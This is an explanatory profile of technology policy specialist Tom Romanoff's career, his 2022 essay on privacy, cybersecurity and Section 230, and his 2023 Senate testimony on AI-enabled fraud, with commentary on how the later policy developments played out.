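# Tom Romanoff's Career and Views on Technology Policy

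## From federal IT consulting to the Bipartisan Policy Center and ACM

Tom Romanoff is a specialist in US technology policy. In January 2025 he became Policy Director of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. Before that he directed the Technology Project at the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a Washington think tank that looks for policies both major parties can support. He had earlier advised US federal agencies on information technology. While at the BPC, he set out his views at some length in a 2022 essay on technology law in the *Ripon Forum*, a centrist Republican magazine, and in testimony on AI and fraud to a Senate committee in November 2023.

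ACM announced his appointment on January 15, 2025, in *Premiere Computing Society Names Seasoned Technology Policy Strategist as Policy Director* (2025). It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026, since no notice of his departure has been found, nor any document from 2026 that names him as Policy Director. Vicki Hanson, the chief executive who welcomed him in 2025, has since left that job, and her successor started on August 3, 2026, according to *ACM Appoints Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO and Executive Director* (2026), but this doesn't show whether the policy staff changed. Some online biographies, such as the speaker page at the Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy (KPIHP), give his old BPC title, which ACM's announcement supersedes.

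Romanoff graduated from Warren Wilson College, a small liberal arts college near Asheville, North Carolina, and then earned a master's degree in public policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Neither ACM nor the Bipartisan Policy Center's staff biography, *Tom Romanoff*, gives dates for his degrees or his arrival at the center.

The earliest job in both accounts is with the United Nations Development Programme, which supports development projects in poorer countries. Romanoff helped it modernise its system for collecting and analysing data around the world. ACM adds that "in that capacity" he spearheaded initiatives on technology's role in government and worked to make digital tools promote transparency and equity. BPC mentioned no such work in connection with the UN job. ACM's release also moves from BPC back to the UN with very little about the federal years in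 between, so an editor may well have cut a sentence about the federal work and left its description attached to the UN job by mistake.

### Federal information technology

Romanoff describes his federal years as advising clients, while BPC describes them in terms a casual reader would take for a government job. According to BPC, he "worked for several years with" the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management and IT policy for federal agencies, "publishing federal-wide IT/Cybersecurity policy" and developing modernisation projects. In *Written Testimony* for the Senate hearing, Romanoff (2023) said he had advised chief information officers and chief information security officers across the government, and that his "clients" included OMB, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's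 purchasing and property. TheBridge's *Tom Romanoff*, a questionnaire he answered for a directory of people in technology and politics, gives his past job as program manager at Northramp, a private company.

Together, these details suggest that Romanoff was a contractor. Civil servants do not usually call agencies their clients, although people on the GSA teams that provide technology help to other agencies for a fee often do. But Romanoff counted GSA itself among his clients, which a GSA employee would be unlikely to do. However, neither he nor BPC used the word "contractor", and the questionnaire has room for only one past job, so he could have been a government employee earlier.

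The difference affects how to read BPC's word "publishing". Under federal procurement rules, a contractor can do the research, write drafts and run the meetings, but a government official has to make the policy decisions. If Romanoff was a contractor, he helped to prepare policies that OMB then issued, which gave him influence over their wording and detail but not the final decision.

Such an adviser works with chief information officers, who are responsible for an agency's computer systems and what the agency spends on them, and chief information security officers, who are responsible for keeping intruders out. Both regularly receive instructions, many of them from OMB. When a new one arrives, the adviser works out which of the agency's systems it affects, drafts a plan with a timetable, gathers information from other offices and prepares the report that goes back to the White House. The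 rest of the job is advising on new technology, for instance whether a cloud service could do the work of an ageing data centre and whether the security rules allow it. Romanoff mentioned both kinds of work, "emerging technologies and compliance with existing regulations". His clients included OMB, which writes many of the instructions, as well as the FDA and GSA, which have to follow them.

He also told the senators that he had led teams working on two government-wide initiatives, the President's Management Agenda and the Federal Data Strategy.

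The President's Management Agenda is a set of goals for how the government runs itself, such as replacing obsolete computer systems or hiring people faster. Presidents of both parties have issued one, and OMB oversees the work. The Trump administration's version of March 2018 put IT modernisation and better use of data near the top. The leaders assigned to each goal had to publish regular updates on their progress.

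The Federal Data Strategy grew out of that 2018 agenda. Federal agencies hold enormous amounts of data, from harvest records to hospital bills, and much of it sat in systems that other offices could not search or did not know existed. OMB issued the strategy in June 2019 as ten principles and forty practices, with yearly action plans to turn them into tasks. The 2020 plan required each agency to set up a data governance body, assess how well it was managing its data, and publish an inventory. Most of this work is coordination between offices that don't particularly want it.

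Romanoff claims to have led teams within these initiatives, rather than the initiatives themselves, and he did not tell the committee what his teams produced. Work on the strategy began in 2018, so his federal career must have lasted at least until then.

### The Bipartisan Policy Center

Former Senate majority leaders Howard Baker and Bob Dole, both Republicans, and Tom Daschle and George Mitchell, both Democrats, founded BPC in 2007. Its premise is that a law is more likely to pass, and to survive the next election, if both parties helped shape it. BPC typically brings together former officials from each party, outside experts and people from the affected industries, has them negotiate recommendations, and then takes the result to Congress. Romanoff described his job there as leading "research and advocacy". The advocacy is important because BPC wants its proposals to become law. He said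 BPC consulted hundreds of experts from companies, universities and civil society for a national AI strategy it developed with two members of the House.

The drawback of this method is that an idea only one party will accept tends to be dropped, however good it is, and the proposals that survive can be modest. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the bolder idea was to pass, and the US Congress has given little sign that it would pass bold technology laws.

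BPC is a nonprofit funded by foundations, companies and individual donors. The corporate funding matters most for its independence because the Technology Project worked on competition law, privacy and content moderation, areas where large technology companies have a great deal to lose. The project's web page, Bipartisan Policy Center's *Technology*, lists subjects, events and staff but not funders, so readers cannot tell from it whether any company helped pay for work on rules that would apply to that company. This gap in the page's disclosure is not evidence that a donor shaped a recommendation.

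ACM credits Romanoff with work at the project on AI, data privacy, cybersecurity, augmented reality, competition in the technology sector, cloud computing, space technologies and online content moderation. BPC also ran a series of blog posts on broadband because people without a good connection fell further behind during the pandemic. Its staff interviewed experts and analysed competing bills to build a "resource hub" on the dispute over antitrust law and large technology companies. The hub's stated aim was to "facilitate a standard narrative in the debate", which seems to mean a shared account of what the two sides disagree about. A separate initiative dealt with "XR", an umbrella term for virtual and augmented reality, which surgeons were already using to practise and retailers to train staff.

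The Bipartisan Policy Center named four contacts for all this work: Romanoff as director, John Soroushian as senior associate director, Danielle Draper as project manager and Sabine Neschke as senior policy analyst. Others may also have worked on it. Still, a team of about that size could not have done deep original research on every subject in the list, and much of the output consisted of explainers, blog posts and public events.

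The events also give a rough picture of how the project's work shifted. In 2022 it held one on the online practices of large technology companies and another on whether the European Union could end up setting AI standards for the United States. Early in 2023 it held one on the year's main cybersecurity risks. By the spring of 2024 the topics were elections and digital literacy in the age of AI, and five of the six newest publications on the page had AI in their titles. Their subjects included small businesses, the workforce and AI literacy. One of the five welcomed the Senate AI roadmap, a list of policy priorities that four senators from both parties, led by Chuck Schumer, had published in May 2024. The sixth publication was a report on what self-driving cars could do for underserved communities.

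Romanoff told TheBridge that the project tried to build "collaborative spaces" where government and companies could deal with each other. He said innovators can learn from policymakers to understand regulation, consult the people a product will affect, and anticipate and reduce the harm it might do to society. He also said policymakers can learn from innovators how much technology can do for complex problems, and the value of "a culture of experimentation and risk-taking".

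These are short answers to a friendly questionnaire, and almost anyone in Washington technology policy could agree with them. But they are in tension, because a company that follows the first piece of advice will slow down to look for harm before it acts, while a government that follows the second will act before it is sure. Romanoff did not say which should take priority when they conflict, though arguments over technology bills are usually about that question.

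His remarks on working habits are more distinctive. He called project planning and stakeholder engagement "two sides of the same coin", and his job advice was "Network widely, persistently." He recommended the long read *Informal Networks: The Company Behind the Chart*, by David Krackhardt and Jeffrey Hanson, which argues that an organisation's real work gets done through personal ties that its official chart does not show. Asked to name the most tech-savvy lawmaker, he did not address savviness but praised Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and one of BPC's two partners on the AI strategy, for what he had done for technology in government. These remarks sound like those of someone who came up through programme management, where a plan fails if the right people have not agreed to it.

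### ACM

When Romanoff joined ACM, he moved from a bipartisan organisation to a non-partisan one. BPC looks for terms that Republicans and Democrats can both accept, while ACM offers lawmakers technical expertise that is not supposed to depend on whether the parties like it.

Volunteers write the answers. The committees for the United States and Europe sit under a global Technology Policy Council. ACM lists Virginia Dignum as the council's chair for 2024–2025, and lists her and Jeanna Matthews, both academic computer scientists, as co-chairs for 2025–2026. The US committee responds to requests from Congress, the administration and the courts, and also publishes statements on its own initiative. It does most of its substantive work through standing subcommittees. In a description from about 2020, ACM listed eight for US policy, including privacy, security, voting, and AI and algorithmic accountability.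 University professors chaired several of them. ACM listed its policy director at the time, Adam Eisgrau, as an *ex officio* member, meaning that he belonged because of his staff job.

That arrangement fits the role ACM announced for Romanoff, which is to "coordinate and support" its policy work around the world. The role does not include deciding ACM's positions. Romanoff emphasized the volunteers, saying that their "only agenda" was to inform people and serve the public interest. That description is a little too generous, since some of them work for employers with a stake in technology law. He also said he wanted to bring more members into the policy teams, but the announcement includes no more specific plan.

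ACM recommends policy more directly in some publications than in others. It says the main purpose of its TechBriefs, short bulletins on the effects of a particular technology, is to inform rather than to argue for specific policies. Its US committee has gone further, and in 2020 it joined a letter urging state governors and election directors not to use internet voting in any form.

The committee's more recent work on AI is similar. Larry Medsker and Ella Scallan summarised its 2025 recommendations in AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025 and what to expect* (2026). The committee called for clear documentation of AI systems, rigorous standards for evaluating them and effective oversight. It warned that chatbots could manipulate children, and it repeated an older call to pause facial recognition in high-risk settings where harm to civil rights is foreseeable. For AI agents, which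 take actions on their own, it wanted clear lines of responsibility and strong monitoring.

ACM lists Medsker as chair of the US committee from 2023 to 2025, so he was not a neutral reviewer of this record. He and Scallan wrote that the committee's guidance influenced policy discussions in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure, but they named no law or agency decision that changed because of it. They also did not mention Romanoff. Romanoff held the staff post for at least part of the year in which these recommendations appeared and may have helped with any of them, but they are credited to the committee.

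When ACM hired him, Romanoff also taught part-time as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, which trains students for careers in public policy and management, the field of his master's degree. He had served on the university's alumni board too. ACM says his teaching draws on his practical experience of AI and technology policy.

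## Privacy, cybersecurity, research funding and platform liability

When the *Ripon Forum* published Romanoff's essay in August 2022, Democrats narrowly controlled Congress and the midterm elections were three months away. In *Where Bipartisan Opportunities Exist for Tech Reform*, Romanoff (2022) observed that both parties wanted to rein in large technology companies but agreed on little about how to regulate them. Meanwhile, the European Union was passing laws that governed how American companies operated abroad, and Russia and China were using cyberattacks to get sensitive information. He advised Congress to start with a national privacy law, cybersecurity measures and public funding for research, all of which he thought had broad support.

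### A national privacy law

Romanoff called privacy "the most difficult" of the three, although his essay was about starting where people agree. His case for a privacy law was mostly about cost. The EU, China and a growing number of US states were each writing their own rules, so people's protection depended on where they went online, and a company with customers everywhere had to follow all the rules. He expected this to raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

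He also made the broader claim that the privacy problem was the "root of techlash", the backlash against technology companies. He gave no evidence, but the claim has some merit. Platforms use data about people to decide which posts and advertisements to show them, so a complaint about harmful posts is often partly a complaint about data. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, made a similar argument for a children's privacy bill in 2023. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tech Policy Trifecta* quotes him calling young people's data the "raw material" for algorithms that spread posts promoting eating disorders and self-harm.

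The claim is hard to defend as an explanation of the whole backlash, though. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Republican Midterm Agenda*, a post from the autumn of 2022, lists privacy as only one of the industry's controversies, alongside antitrust investigations, the radicalisation of extremists, alleged liberal bias and harm to children. A privacy law would not make Amazon smaller or settle whether Twitter should have banned a president. Europe is probably the best test, because its comprehensive privacy law took effect in 2018 and the EU still adopted two more major laws in 2022, on the market power of large platforms and on illegal content. The American backlash has also shifted to newer issues. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, described growing anger in both parties over data centres, the speed of AI development and surveillance technology,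 of which only the last is mainly about privacy.

Romanoff made a stronger related point that many other technology bills would work better with a federal privacy law in place. The Bipartisan Policy Center explainer traced how three bills from 2023, on children's privacy, AI-generated political advertisements and content moderation, would each affect the other two areas. A limit on using children's data for advertising, for example, could force platforms to rebuild the automated systems that sort their content. The explainer also listed conflicts, so a privacy law would help some later bills and hinder others. A platform that collects less data may find it harder to spot bot accounts, test its AI for bias or keep unsuitable material away from children.

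Romanoff called the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) "a new starting place". Under the bill's main rule, data minimisation, a company could collect, use and share only the data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide what a customer had asked for, or to serve other purposes listed in the bill. A shop's app could take an address to deliver a parcel, but could not copy the customer's contacts just because a privacy policy mentioned it. Under the more common American approach, the company discloses what it does with data and the customer clicks "agree".

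The bill would also have let people see, correct and delete their data. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, it would have banned targeted advertising to people under 17, set up a public registry of data brokers, and required the largest firms to check their algorithms for civil rights violations.

Earlier privacy bills had failed over two disputes, and the ADPPA's sponsors tried to compromise on both. On state law, businesses wanted a single national standard that would override the states' rules, while privacy advocates wanted states to remain free to pass stricter ones. The bill overrode most state privacy law but left a long list of exceptions, including Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. On private lawsuits, advocates wanted individuals to be able to sue because regulators have limited staff and tend to pursue the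 biggest cases, while businesses feared too many claims. The sponsors allowed suits, but only for some violations, after a series of notices, and starting two years after the bill became law.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the compromise bill by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022. But Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, declined to bring it to the floor because her state's leaders objected to losing parts of their own law, as Kerry (2026) recounts in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell, also a Democrat, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak.

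California had a weak case that its own law offered stronger protections. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* cites a comparison by three advocacy groups, which judged the federal bill stronger on 14 of 25 points, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. But Pelosi also said that states must be able to respond to rapid changes in technology, and a comparison of the 2022 texts doesn't address that concern. If a federal law overrides state laws, the rules stay the same until Congress acts again, which could take a long time on privacy.

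The ADPPA had about as much bipartisan support as a major bill can get. It died because of a dispute between the federal government and one large state, and because a committee chair from the majority party withheld support. This history is a problem for Romanoff's essay, which presented disagreement between the parties as the main obstacle.

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, made a second attempt in April 2024, when they released the American Privacy Rights Act. BPC Action (2024), the center's advocacy arm, praised them and asked for added protection for children. McMorris Rodgers later dropped a civil rights provision to satisfy Republicans, which lost her Democratic support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed allowing private lawsuits. The bill fared worse than the first attempt and never reached a vote in the full committee.

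House Republicans then wrote a bill by themselves. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 22, 2026, as Zweifel-Keegan and Botero report in *SECURE Data Act*. It would broadly override state privacy laws and allow no private lawsuits. It would also limit data collection to what is relevant to the purposes a company discloses, so companies would largely set their own limits. ITIF, a think tank that supports the bill, praises it in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) for avoiding the exceptions that weakened the national standard in the two earlier bills. The privacy group EPIC calls the rules "too permissive" in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* and recommends going back to the ADPPA's approach to data minimisation.

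As of late 2026 the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP, who said in September that the chance of passing one by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The patchwork of state laws that worried Romanoff has grown. BPC counted seven states with their own privacy laws in 2022, and supporters of the SECURE Data Act counted 22 in June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and one in Vermont takes effect in 2028.

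This growth strengthens his argument about costs but makes the politics harder, because more legislators now have a state law to defend. The pressure from Europe may also be easing. Third Way's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* describes a campaign by the president of the European Commission to roll back the EU's rules on privacy and AI.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Frank Pallone, one of the ADPPA's original negotiators, is in line to chair the House committee again. But President Trump can still veto legislation, and ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026) is surely right that neither party can pass a privacy law alone. A new bill would have to settle the same two disputes, with about three times as many state laws at stake.

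### Cybersecurity and research funding

Cybersecurity fits Romanoff's advice better than privacy does, because Congress had already passed cybersecurity laws with votes from both parties, though he named none. One recent example was a March 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks to the government.

He suggested three next steps: digital identification to fight online fraud, training for cybersecurity workers, and a more secure digital supply chain. Supply chain security matters because an organisation can protect its own network well and still install a supplier's infected software. In 2020, Russian hackers got into several federal agencies through an infected update from the company SolarWinds. Digital identification is the most contentious step, because a system that can prove who people are also holds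 sensitive records about them. That supports his point that other measures would benefit from having a privacy law first.

Romanoff argued for research funding by pointing to familiar technologies that he said began in government laboratories. His examples were the internet and the green revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in the mid-twentieth century. The internet is a good example because it grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid for, but the green revolution is weaker because the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, funded much of the early work. He listed quantum computing, AI, 6G wireless networks and high-capacity batteries as the next technologies to develop, and warned that the country might lack the materials and skilled people to build them.

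Soon after Romanoff mentioned USICA, a Senate bill on competition with China, Congress passed its successor, the CHIPS and Science Act, with votes from both parties. It became law on August 9, 2022. The Act provided about $52 billion outright for the semiconductor industry. For most of the scientific research, it only authorised spending, setting targets that later Congresses would have to fund.

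Appropriations fell well short of the Act's targets. For 2024 the Act set a target of more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, but Congress provided about $9 billion, less than the year before. Romanoff was right that both parties would vote for a research bill, but their support was much weaker when research had to compete with other spending in the annual budget.

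### Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith.

Inserra's defence of the law for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* (2026), recounts the classic case. In 1995, someone posted anonymous advertisements on America Online (AOL) for items with slogans celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing. The advertisements told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received many angry calls and threats. AOL took posts down when he complained, but new ones kept appearing, and he sued the company for doing too little.

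Zeran lost because Section 230 protected AOL, an online service, from being treated as the publisher of posts that someone else had written. The law did not protect the author, but the author was anonymous, so Zeran had no one he could realistically sue. Under an earlier court ruling, AOL might have become liable once he had told it about the posts.

Romanoff was cautious, writing that if the parties could agree on any law about online bias and misinformation, it would be a reform of Section 230. The reform could come through "carve-outs" that remove platforms' legal protection for particular kinds of content, or through new laws aimed at particular harms. Agreement was difficult because many Republicans thought platforms removed too much content, especially from conservatives, while many Democrats thought they removed too little. Most misinformation is also legal, and removing a platform's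 protection achieves little when a post gives nobody grounds to sue.

Congress had tried one carve-out, a 2018 law known as FOSTA that removed the protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Inserra regards FOSTA as a warning because platforms, unable to cheaply separate illegal posts from legal ones, also deleted sex education and safety advice among sex workers, while prosecutors rarely used the law. He also argues that Section 230 matters most to small companies. Getting a lawsuit dismissed early typically costs $15,000 to $40,000, and fighting one to the end can cost hundreds of thousands. This is a serious objection to broad carve-outs, though it would do little to help someone in Zeran's position.

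Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, want to repeal Section 230. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has five sponsors from each party and would end the law's protection two years after enactment. In a statement from the Office of Senator Lindsey Graham (2025), Graham said victims should "have their day in court". Durbin said the deadline would force companies "to come to the table", so he evidently sees repeal partly as a way to make them negotiate. He renewed the call in March 2026, after juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). But Section 230 was still in force when the juries reached those verdicts, which suggests that some victims can win without repeal.

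In *Sunset and Renew*, Stanger, Lanier and Tang propose to keep the protection for what people post but not for a company's use of algorithms to spread it. This is close to what Romanoff calls a carve-out. It probably wouldn't have helped Zeran, because his tormentor simply posted on a message board.

New laws have made more progress than Romanoff's other route. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed a related bill in January 2026 that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those responsible, and it then went to the House, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action to Protect Children Online*. Neither measure addresses political bias or misinformation, which Romanoff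 was writing about. BPC came closer to what followed in an autumn 2022 post. It said the parties did not agree on Section 230 and that there was more room for compromise on protecting children and making platforms explain how they moderate content.

BPC also filed a brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the first Supreme Court case on the scope of Section 230. The family of a student killed in an Islamic State attack in Paris argued that Google was partly responsible because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. BPC argued that Congress, rather than the courts, should decide how far Section 230's protection extends. It cited FOSTA, which Inserra treats as a cautionary tale, as proof that Congress could fix the law when necessary.

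In May 2023 the Court did not decide whether Section 230 applied, because it held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that failing to remove enough terrorist content did not amount to aiding terrorism. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Critical Protection of Section 230 Leaves Much Needed Room for Congress*, Romanoff called the law "critically important" to the modern internet and welcomed the chance for Congress to debate changes. BPC had told the Court that Congress was "poised" to address the issue, but almost three years later Durbin was still asking Congress to do so.

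### The political forecasts

Romanoff predicted that Republicans would probably take the House, and they did. This was fairly likely, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. He also noted Republicans' interest in investigating bias against conservatives online, and in early 2023 the new House majority subpoenaed the heads of several large technology companies about content moderation.

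He also correctly predicted that Democrats would pursue competition policy through federal agencies. The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising business in January 2023 and Apple in March 2024, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he had also named, issued a rule in 2024 to supervise large payment apps, but Congress overturned it the following year.

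He was less accurate in treating competition as a Democratic cause. The first Trump administration had filed the government's earlier case against Google, over its search engine, in 2020. In January 2022 a Senate committee had approved a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican, was a lead sponsor. The bill never got a floor vote, but it had the kind of cross-party backing Romanoff was looking for. He did not mention it in his essay.

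## Artificial intelligence, fraud and the role of Congress

### House Resolution 1250

BPC's work on AI began in partnership with two House members, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. Romanoff told the Senate in 2023 that the partnership began in 2018, but according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Announces New AI Initiative*, Hurd announced it in October 2019. Romanoff may have been thinking of a report on AI that Hurd and Kelly published in 2018 through the House subcommittee they led.

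After consulting outside experts, the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) wrote four papers on AI covering the workforce, national security, research and ethics. Its *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* thanks nine companies for helping to fund them, including Amazon; Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants; and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to military and intelligence agencies. All three had an obvious interest in how Congress treated AI. BPC did at least disclose the money in the acknowledgements, which it didn't do on the Technology Project's web page.

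Hurd and Kelly turned the papers into House Resolution 1250, which the House adopted on December 8, 2020. Hurd said on the House floor that he and Kelly had worked on it with BPC and outside experts for "almost a year" (Congressional Record, 2020). The House took up the resolution by unanimous consent, so a single objection could have stopped it.

*H. Res. 1250* (2020), a U.S. House of Representatives resolution, sets out five principles for a national AI strategy and makes dozens of requests under them. The principles are global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research, and ethics, including fairness and privacy. The House wanted more money for AI research and a review of existing laws to find gaps before anyone wrote new ones. It also wanted national security agencies to prioritize AI for non-critical tasks until the systems were reliable enough for more.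 The House also requested talks with China and Russia about AI safety, including crisis communications to reduce the risk of an AI system causing accidental escalation.

The resolution's requests had no legal force. Each begins with "It is the sense of the House", which marks it as the House's opinion. The resolution did not go to the Senate or the president, and it provided no money. Nobody objected, probably in part because it also left out the questions that have since held up AI bills, such as whether federal law should override state law and who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

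*Congress pushes piecemeal AI bills, two lawmakers press cohesive strategy*, a press article republished by the Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, had warned that the recommendations could get "lost in the noise" of other AI strategies. The progress of one request supports this warning. The House asked Congress to consider a national computing and data resource, which would give researchers access to equipment that few universities can afford. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024, but a bill to establish the resource in law was still at the committee stage in June 2026, when the House science committee advanced it, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

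Romanoff told the senators that "we" helped to pass the resolution. BPC can fairly claim that. Donnellan's *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership* quotes BPC's president, Jason Grumet, who counted 50 recommendations and 20 principles from BPC's papers in the resolution. But no known source places Romanoff at BPC in 2020, so the credit belongs to the organisation.

### The testimony on AI and fraud

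Romanoff testified to the Senate Special Committee on Aging on November 16, 2023, at a hearing on how scammers use AI. He argued mainly that generative AI makes fraud cheaper, faster and better targeted. Scammers used to have to choose between sending one clumsy message to a million people and spending days on a convincing message to one person. A language model can write each of those million people a fluent, personal message using details from their social media pages. Romanoff added that many of the criminals work from abroad and are unlikely to be caught.

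He listed five risks to older adults:

- deepfakes that mislead the public or impersonate someone
- phishing messages that copy the style of a person the victim knows
- fake images and documents for identity theft
- false news that moves financial markets
- automated versions of old scams, such as romance and lottery fraud

The last of these may matter most for this group. A romance scam takes weeks of attentive conversation, which used to limit how many victims one criminal could handle. Market manipulation fits the list least well because it can hurt any investor. Romanoff also said that younger people fall victim more often but criminals target older people for larger sums, which is consistent with the Federal Trade Commission's data on reported fraud.

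His first remedy was to use AI to detect and label fake media, though he had doubts about it. A detector is usually a model trained on real and fake examples, and it learns the small traces that particular generators leave. A forger with access to the detector can keep changing a fake until it passes, or train a new generator to do this automatically. The detector's makers then have to collect the new fakes and retrain it. This is why Romanoff expected an "arms race" and called the detectors of the time "unreliable". Watermarks are also limited, because tools built for fraud won't add them.

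Fraud detectors could also raise many false alarms, a problem Romanoff did not mention. Suppose one phone call in a thousand uses a cloned voice, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. It would raise about 50 false alarms for every fake it caught. This strengthens his warning about bias, because a false alarm can mean a frozen bank account. Regulators had fined companies for lending decisions based on factors such as zip codes and name suffixes. He argued that if developers train a fraud detector on decisions like those, the same people will come under suspicion again, on a larger scale.

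Romanoff's most concrete remedy was for banks to check identity in more than one way. Some banks compare each caller's voice with a stored numerical profile of the customer's voice and accept the caller if the match is close enough. A clone made from a recording can be close enough, and customers can't change their voices as they would a stolen password. Romanoff said criminals had already broken into a bank's system like this, but he didn't name the bank. The best-known case from that year was a test in which the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. The bank had also asked for his date of birth, which a thief could easily find.

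A second check helps if the thief has to defeat it separately. For example, a bank could also send a request to an app on the customer's phone. If a voice clone fools the voice check half the time, and the thief controls the customer's phone in one case out of a hundred, he gets past both about once in two hundred attempts. This assumes the two checks are independent, but a scammer can undermine that by calling the customer, pretending to be the bank and asking them to approve the request.

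The bigger limitation of better bank logins is that many scams don't involve breaking into an account. A grandmother who hears what she thinks is her grandson begging for bail money will send it herself, and she'll pass every check because she is the customer.

Romanoff did not endorse any bill. He noted that many members of Congress and state legislators had proposed laws on deepfakes, and he left open how the law should define synthetic media and how far Section 230 should protect platforms that carry it. This approach suited the Aging Committee, which holds hearings but cannot write legislation, though it did not tell senators what to do first.

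He also said that all AI was still "narrow", meaning it could do a given task but was not as smart as a human across different areas. That was a common view in 2023, but general-purpose models now do expert work in many fields. Lau and colleagues report that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month.

### How his evidence holds up

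Romanoff said that Americans lost $3.5 billion to online fraud in 2020 and that losses had "tripled to nearly $9 billion" by 2022, though the second figure is about two and a half times the first. Both come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose totals cover only reported losses and include fraud by phone and other means as well as online. Almost all of the increase came before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it is very weak evidence about generative AI's effect on fraud. Romanoff himself warned the senators against blaming AI for the total.

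Losses have kept rising. People reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2024. The FBI, which counts internet crime separately, recorded $16.6 billion in losses that year, including nearly $5 billion from people over 60. Neither total shows how much criminals took with the help of AI.

Romanoff's main evidence that criminals were already using AI was a survey by McAfee, which sells security software. He said that one in four of the more than 7,000 people surveyed had experienced a voice cloning scam. But that figure combined the 10% who said it had happened to them with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a voice was a clone, which is difficult if clones are as convincing as he said.

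He also wrongly told the committee that the survey took place before ChatGPT was widely used. McAfee ran it in April 2023, and by his own account ChatGPT had reached 100 million users that February. The mistake only slightly weakens his argument, since voice cloning never depended on ChatGPT, but he had called the timing "even more telling" than the survey's result.

Romanoff also seems to have reversed a statistic when he said that 68% of Gen X and baby boomers did not use AI. The number appears to come from a 2023 Salesforce survey, which found that 68% of the people who did not use generative AI belonged to those generations. That figure doesn't measure what share of older people were unfamiliar with the technology.

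### Federal action since the hearing

Romanoff cited the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to report on methods for tracing, labeling and detecting AI-generated content and for preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material. Romanoff incorrectly described it as directing the department to do these things itself. The department's standards agency, NIST, published the report in November 2024.

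The order had also required developers of certain AI systems to share safety test results with the government, according to Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by May 2026 his administration had announced a similar plan to test the most advanced models before their release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) calls the plan overdue but too narrow.

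The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent to use them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images rather than fraud. Lau and colleagues record that two other bills moved forward in Congress in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness. The House passed the Romance Scam Prevention Act, which would make dating services warn users who had been in contact with someone the service had banned for fraud.

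The dating bill is closer to what Romanoff was worried about, because a warning can reach victims before they lose their money. Cloning a voice to steal money is already fraud, and a new right over one's voice would not make a criminal abroad easier to catch.

### The Senate AI roadmap

In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, published the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* after nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates. The roadmap lists "areas of consensus" that the senators thought deserved consideration, but they left the committees to write the laws.

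The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* is an unsigned statement, so it gives the institution's position and not necessarily Romanoff's. BPC backed the roadmap's plans to fund NIST, prepare federal data for use with AI and pass a comprehensive privacy law. It also asked Congress to keep AI funding separate from the general IT budget, so that AI projects would not distract from securing the government's older systems.

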